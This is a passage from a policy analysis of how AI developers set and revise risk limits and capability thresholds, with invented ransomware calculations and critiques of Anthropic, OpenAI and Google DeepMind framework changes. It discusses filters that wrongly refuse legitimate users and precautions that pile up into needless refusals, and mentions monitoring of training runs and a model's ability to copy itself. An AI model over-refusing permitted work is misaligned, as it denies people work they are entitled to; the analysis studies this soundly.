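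Most of the people a filter blocks will probably be innocent, because so few users are malicious. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day, and one in a million comes from someone planning an attack. A filter that refuses an extra 0.38% of requests would add 380,000 refusals a day to stop at most 100 dangerous requests. That would be hard to justify for fraud, where each success does limited harm, but it may well be worth it to prevent a biological weapon.

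Sending a blocked request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, reduces the harm of a mistaken refusal because the user still gets an answer. Exemptions for vetted scientists reduce it further. Developers can then use stricter filters, although a two-month wait for approval still delays a researcher's work. Developers should therefore publish how long they take to approve legitimate applicants and what share they wrongly turn away, along with the success rate of their filters.

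## Revising thresholds when evidence or law changes

The numbers behind a release decision can turn out to be wrong. More criminals than expected may use the model, a filter may fail, or a legislature may pass a stricter law. The developer then has to make revisions, which companies usually announce as an "update" to their framework, though that word can cover three quite different changes.

### Three kinds of revision

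A *new estimate of risk* changes what the developer believes a model will do, while the limit stays the same. If there are more ransomware groups than the developer assumed, the same model with the same safeguards will add more losses than estimated and may exceed the hypothetical limit of $50 million a year.

A *new capability threshold* changes the level of ability at which the developer expects the risk to reach the limit. In the earlier invented example with five hacking tasks, the threshold was the fourth task, because a model that could solve only the third would add $30 million a year, which is below the $50 million limit. If the experts later raise that estimate to $55 million, the threshold has to move to the third task, although the limit stays the same.

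A *new limit* changes how much harm the developer accepts. Evidence about a model can't justify that change by itself, because the limit depends on how much harm the people at risk should have to tolerate. Better reasons are a new law, a public consultation, or another developer joining several that share a fixed total of acceptable harm.

Outsiders often can't tell which kind of revision a company has made. If it decides that some ability no longer calls for strong safeguards, it may have learned that the ability is less dangerous than it thought, or it may have become willing to accept more danger. A published limit on acceptable risk would help outsiders tell which. Some revisions keep every threshold but reduce what the company must do once a model crosses one. Unless the company can show that the new safeguards work equally well, it has in effect loosened its limit.

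### What should trigger a revision

| What happens | What to revise | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| A trial finds more or less uplift than expected | The estimate, then perhaps the capability threshold | Either |
| An incident reveals unexpected misuse | The estimate | Tighter |
| A safeguard fails | The estimate of residual risk | Tighter |
| Defences improve | The estimate, then perhaps the capability threshold | Looser |
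| A new threat appears | The list of threat profiles, with a limit and a capability threshold for the new one | Tighter |
| A new law takes effect | The limit, or the capability threshold if the law specifies one | Usually tighter |

Anthropic says that laboratory studies of biological risk take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. A late result that shows high risk should therefore count for more than one that shows low risk. If an older model gave novices a lot of help, a newer one probably does too, and the developer should act, but a newer model might give a lot of help even if the older one gave little.

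Incidents are easier to interpret if the developer has predicted how many will occur. With safeguards that stop 90% of the added harm, the hypothetical ransomware estimate includes 22 extra successful attacks a year, so one more attack is no reason to change it, but forty in six months would be. In the biological profile, a single serious attempt that gets past the safeguards justifies a review.

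The repeal of a law is a weak reason to loosen a limit, because repeal removes a legal minimum without making the harm any more acceptable.

### More ransomware groups than expected

Suppose the developer in the invented example chose general release, with safeguards that stop 90% of the added harm. It had forecast that 250 ransomware groups would be active once the model was available, but monitoring now shows 300 groups using it.

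| | Forecast (invented) | After monitoring (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 250 | 300 |
| Successful attacks without safeguards | 320 | 384 |
| Losses without safeguards | $640 million | $768 million |
| Added to the $200 million baseline | $440 million | $568 million |
| Added after 90% safeguards | $44 million | $56.8 million |
| Share that safeguards must stop | 88.6% | 91.2% |

The number of groups is 20% higher, but the added loss before safeguards is 29% higher because the baseline hasn't changed. The release is now $6.8 million over the limit. To get back to the limit, the developer has to raise the share of harm its safeguards block from 90% to 91.2%, which means cutting the harm that gets through by about an eighth. If it can't do that, it has to narrow access. Vetted access, which lets through 1% of the harm in this example, would add only about $5.7 million in losses.

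The release is over the limit even if the 50 extra groups would have existed without the model. Including them in the baseline raises it to $250 million, but the model still adds $518 million before safeguards and $51.8 million after them. The count of 300 may be too low, because monitoring finds only the groups it can recognise.

This is a new estimate under the same limit. The company could also comply by raising the limit to $57 million, but nothing has made an extra $7 million in losses more acceptable. A new law could legitimately change the limit. If it capped added losses at $40 million, the safeguards would have to prevent 93% of the losses the model would otherwise add.

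The developer could have calculated before the release that 90% safeguards would no longer be enough at 274 groups. It could then have promised to start strengthening them at 260 groups, when the estimate would be about $46.6 million, and to narrow access at 274 if the stronger safeguards weren't ready.

### A sound procedure for revisions

Such triggers need to be in writing before the release, along with a deadline and the name of whoever must act. They work better if they refer to the factors in the risk estimate, such as the number of groups or their success rate, rather than to particular tests. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand in practice.

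The developer should also publish dated reasons for each revision, explaining which of the three things changed, whether the change is tighter or looser, and whether any current model would get a different verdict under the new version. The last item matters most because it shows readers when a threshold moved just as a model reached it. Anthropic does part of this well by publishing a marked-up comparison with each recent version, so readers can find every altered word. But it gives some reasons in very general terms. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", and readers can't tell from that whether more or fewer models would now cross it.

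Outside reviewers should see a proposed loosening before it takes effect, and the people who approve it should not gain from the release. Neither practice is standard. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose consent isn't required. The Trust does have to approve a risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk, so it has more power over one use of the policy than over a rewrite of the policy. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were good. OpenAI says that an internal group of its leaders recommends safeguards and that senior management makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee.

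Loosening a threshold should require stronger evidence than tightening one, because a missing safeguard can do far more harm than an unnecessary one and because the developer saves money by loosening. One rule is to tighten when the central estimate of risk exceeds the limit, but to loosen only when the upper end of the plausible range is below the limit.

Suppose better backups seem to have cut the average ransomware loss from $2 million to $1 million. With 300 groups, the model would then add $284 million in losses before safeguards, and the safeguards would need to stop 82.4% of that. But if the true average could still be as high as $1.7 million, they would need to stop 89.6%. Under this rule, the developer could relax the safeguards only slightly until it had better data.

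If precautions are easy to add and hard to remove, they will pile up, and biologists and security researchers will face more refusals each year, including some that prevent no misuse. A company might also hesitate to take precautions if it expects to be stuck with them. Review dates would help with both problems. A developer could set a review six months after adopting a precaution, when it would have to either justify keeping the precaution or show that the risk is within the limit without it. The precaution should not lapse automatically, because the developer could then loosen its safeguards by doing nothing.

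### How companies have revised their frameworks

None of the companies in the table states a numerical risk limit, so the middle column is partly a matter of judgement.

| Revision | What kind it was | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | In effect, a new limit | Looser on risk, stricter on disclosure |
| Anthropic, 3.0 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | New capability thresholds and review rules | Mixed |
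| OpenAI, rewrite of April 2025 | New capability thresholds, and possibly a new limit | Mixed |
| OpenAI, rewrite announced in August 2026 | Unclear until OpenAI publishes it | Tighter in practice so far |
| Google DeepMind, 3 to 3.1 | A new, lower capability threshold | Tighter |

### Anthropic's change of promise

Anthropic revised its policy several times before 2026. In October 2024 it downgraded one of its original thresholds, for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, to a "checkpoint" that would only prompt more tests. It had decided that this ability, at the level it first envisioned, didn't require its ASL-3 safeguards. Loosening a capability threshold should have a reason based on risk, as this revision did.

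Other changes in the same version are harder to defend. Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between its models and the thresholds because testing was too immature to establish how large the buffer should be, even though uncertainty is usually a reason for a larger safety margin. But the same version also introduced the cautious burden of proof that Anthropic later applied to Claude Opus 4.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that commitment in its unconditional form. The main argument was that careful developers shouldn't have to pause while careless ones go ahead, but Anthropic gave three further explanations:

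- The thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its biology tests could no longer settle whether the risk was low or high, which left it with a weak case for persuading others to act.
- Governments had been slow to act on AI safety and had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards that more capable models would need. Anthropic cited RAND's finding that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

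Anthropic could have technically kept the old promise by defining its higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet. It said this would have undermined the policy's intent, and being open about the change was better.

Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. The promise also covers less misuse than it seems to, because "highly capable" means able to automate AI research. A model that could help a team develop a novel weapon but could not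 automate research would trigger neither commitment.

The change exposed Anthropic to the charge that it had broken its promise. On a narrow reading, Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to keep it, when it had not yet defined most of the higher safeguards. Also in its defence, the company had always said the policy would evolve, and it published the new version openly. It kept its existing protections and promised much more detailed reports.

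But that is little comfort to anyone who relied on it. A promise to pause matters most when pausing becomes expensive, and by February Anthropic's models had "clearly approached" some of its thresholds. The company also says it knew from the start that it might be unable to provide the later safeguards alone. It had not foreseen that governments would do so little to help, but their inaction doesn't make a catastrophe more acceptable. I would call this a looser limit, though Anthropic presents it as a more realistic way to manage the same risks.

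Version 3.0 also introduced a list of public safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the current policy, Anthropic says it will try not to make these goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This is a good rule for any threshold. The February rewrite would have had trouble meeting it, since one reason for the rewrite was that the old requirements were too hard for Anthropic to meet alone.

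The four updates since then have been smaller:

- *Version 3.1*, in April, clarified the threshold for automated research and noted that Anthropic may pause even when neither promise to delay applies.
- *Version 3.2*, later that month, let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.
- *Version 3.3*, in May, revised the novel weapons threshold.
- *Version 3.4*, in July, required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a public risk report, but reduced the number of employees who must receive the full text from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200.

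Version 3.4 also narrowed the threshold for automated research. If AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress slow down, so that overall progress stays constant, Anthropic won't treat the threshold as crossed. Anthropic says it wants to detect self-reinforcing progress. The change also affects misuse, because the same threshold determines when the promises to delay apply and when a heavily redacted report needs an outside review.

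Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on policy changes since the previous report, including changes to the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research. Presenting these changes alongside the new risk estimates is good practice, since it lets readers check whether a verdict changed because of the evidence or the policy's wording.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Two days later, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy, so the company was acting more cautiously without revising its thresholds. It can end such a pause as freely as it began it, unless it commits to conditions for resuming releases.

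### OpenAI's two rewrites

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's April 2025 rewrite as a set of "targeted improvements". Some of the changes clearly fit that description. OpenAI reduced its risk levels to two, High and Critical, and attached specific duties to each. It also began to require separate reports on whether safeguards work, and it tightened the Critical threshold for cyberattacks by making it easier to cross.

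Other changes loosened the framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from it, planning to handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The framework no longer required OpenAI to hold back a model at any level of persuasive ability, although the other measures may well stop more abuse than a capability threshold would. European law later led OpenAI to cover part of the subject again, but only in a separate document for regulators, which shows that a change in the law need not change the voluntary framework.

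The 2025 rewrite also added OpenAI's provision on careless competitors, which in effect sets a looser limit under certain conditions. Its procedure is better than most because OpenAI wrote the trigger in advance, but OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions are met.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the first warning signs from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced it would revise the framework again. Axios noted that most of the framework dated from 2023. OpenAI wanted the new version to unify its safeguards across training and release, and to suit the environments where future models will work.

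OpenAI changed its practices before the new text was in place. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. "At least as capable as Sol" is in effect a new capability threshold, much lower than Critical and aimed mainly at what models might do on their own.

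As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to its April 2025 framework, which it still used when it rated Astra as Critical on 1 September. On 28 September, OpenAI said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", referring to safety documents for training runs. That framework may or may not be the promised successor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers containment, monitoring and the disclosure of incidents.

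It is also unclear who at OpenAI is assessing catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Whoever writes the new thresholds will know which models OpenAI has released and which it hopes to release next, and will be tempted to set the thresholds just above those models' abilities. OpenAI could reassure outsiders by applying both the old and new thresholds to Astra and publishing both results. If Astra were Critical under the old thresholds but not the new ones, OpenAI would have to explain what it had learned that led it to consider the same abilities less dangerous.

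### Google DeepMind's lower level

Version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, had only critical levels for misuse. The 2026 framework keeps those for weapons and cyberattacks and adds a lower "tracked" level for weapons, which covers significant but not severe harm. This new capability threshold tightens the framework, because a model can now require safeguards and a review before it reaches the critical level. It is also partly a new limit, since Google previously had no threshold for harm of that size. The revision did not loosen the critical level when it added the lower one.

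### A capability the thresholds do not name

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a threat that tests how well the published thresholds work when something unexpected happens. While evaluating unreleased models, each company had independently found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the encryption now used on the internet. Their "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography" (December 2026) does not identify the algorithms or explain how the companies found the flaws. The companies had informed the US government beforehand and saw no immediate danger to the public. The newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was genuine, according to The Record's "UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat..." (December 2026).

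None of Anthropic's four capability thresholds mentions cryptography or cyberattacks. The closest covers automated research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI, but cryptography would also fit. However, Anthropic currently tests this threshold only for AI research, and a model has to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams to cross it. A model could find one very damaging flaw without doing that.

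OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks comes closer, but it concerns working attacks on well-protected systems, and someone still has to turn a mathematical weakness into a practical attack. The attack could then affect every system that relies on the algorithm, which would easily meet OpenAI's requirement of "many" systems, but a tester who waited until then would recognize the danger very late. Critical is also OpenAI's highest level, so the framework has no further threshold for a model that is already at Critical and then learns to break encryption.

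Google's threshold is the most adaptable of the three because it refers to harm rather than a method. But Google could hardly estimate the harm without knowing which algorithms are affected.

The right revision here is to add a threat profile and a matching capability threshold. The most worrying actor is probably a state that has been storing other countries' encrypted messages, because replacing an algorithm protects future messages but not those the state has already copied. The capability threshold could be the ability to find, without expert guidance, a previously unknown weakness that makes a widely used algorithm much easier to break. Developers would have to define "much easier" numerically before they tested the next model.

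The safeguards would also have to differ from those for ransomware. Once a model has found the weakness, a few pages of notes may be as dangerous as the model, because an attacker who has them doesn't need the model. Refusals and account checks don't protect those notes, so the developer has to guard its own test results as carefully as its weights. Even then, secrecy may not last long, since two companies made such discoveries separately and a third could do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to the newer standards, and many hospitals and local governments will probably take longer.

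No framework can list every dangerous ability in advance. A company could cover unlisted abilities with a general rule, but only if it has stated a limit on harm. Under that rule, any newly discovered ability would count as having crossed a threshold until the company had shown that the ability's risk was within the limit.
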